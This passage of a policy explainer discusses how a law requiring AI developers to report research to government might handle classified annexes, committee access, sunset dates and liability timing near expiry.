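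An agency could evade this safeguard by putting everything important in a classified annex and sending it only to the intelligence committees. To prevent this, Congress could require that the annex also go to the commerce committees. Their members don't need security clearances to read it, but their staff do, and a senator without a cleared aide may struggle to understand a 60-page annex about AI agents.

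### When should the arrangement end?

An expiry date forces Congress to decide whether an arrangement still makes sense. If an emergency led Congress to let the NSA read every report, a two-year limit would prevent that access from becoming permanent through neglect. Supporters could still avoid the review by attaching a renewal to a must-pass bill. Congress could make this harder by requiring the inspector general to publish an assessment six months before the deadline.

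Expiry dates can also worry companies. Suppose a developer reports item (c) in the eleventh month of the 12-month liability limit, and an agency opens a case in the fourteenth. The developer needs to know which date determines whether it is protected. If it is the date of the case, companies will have less reason to be candid as the deadline approaches. Congress may also miss the deadline for renewal, as it did with the 2015 law on sharing cyber threats. A law on research reports could let the duty to report expire while keeping the use limits in force for every report companies had already sent.
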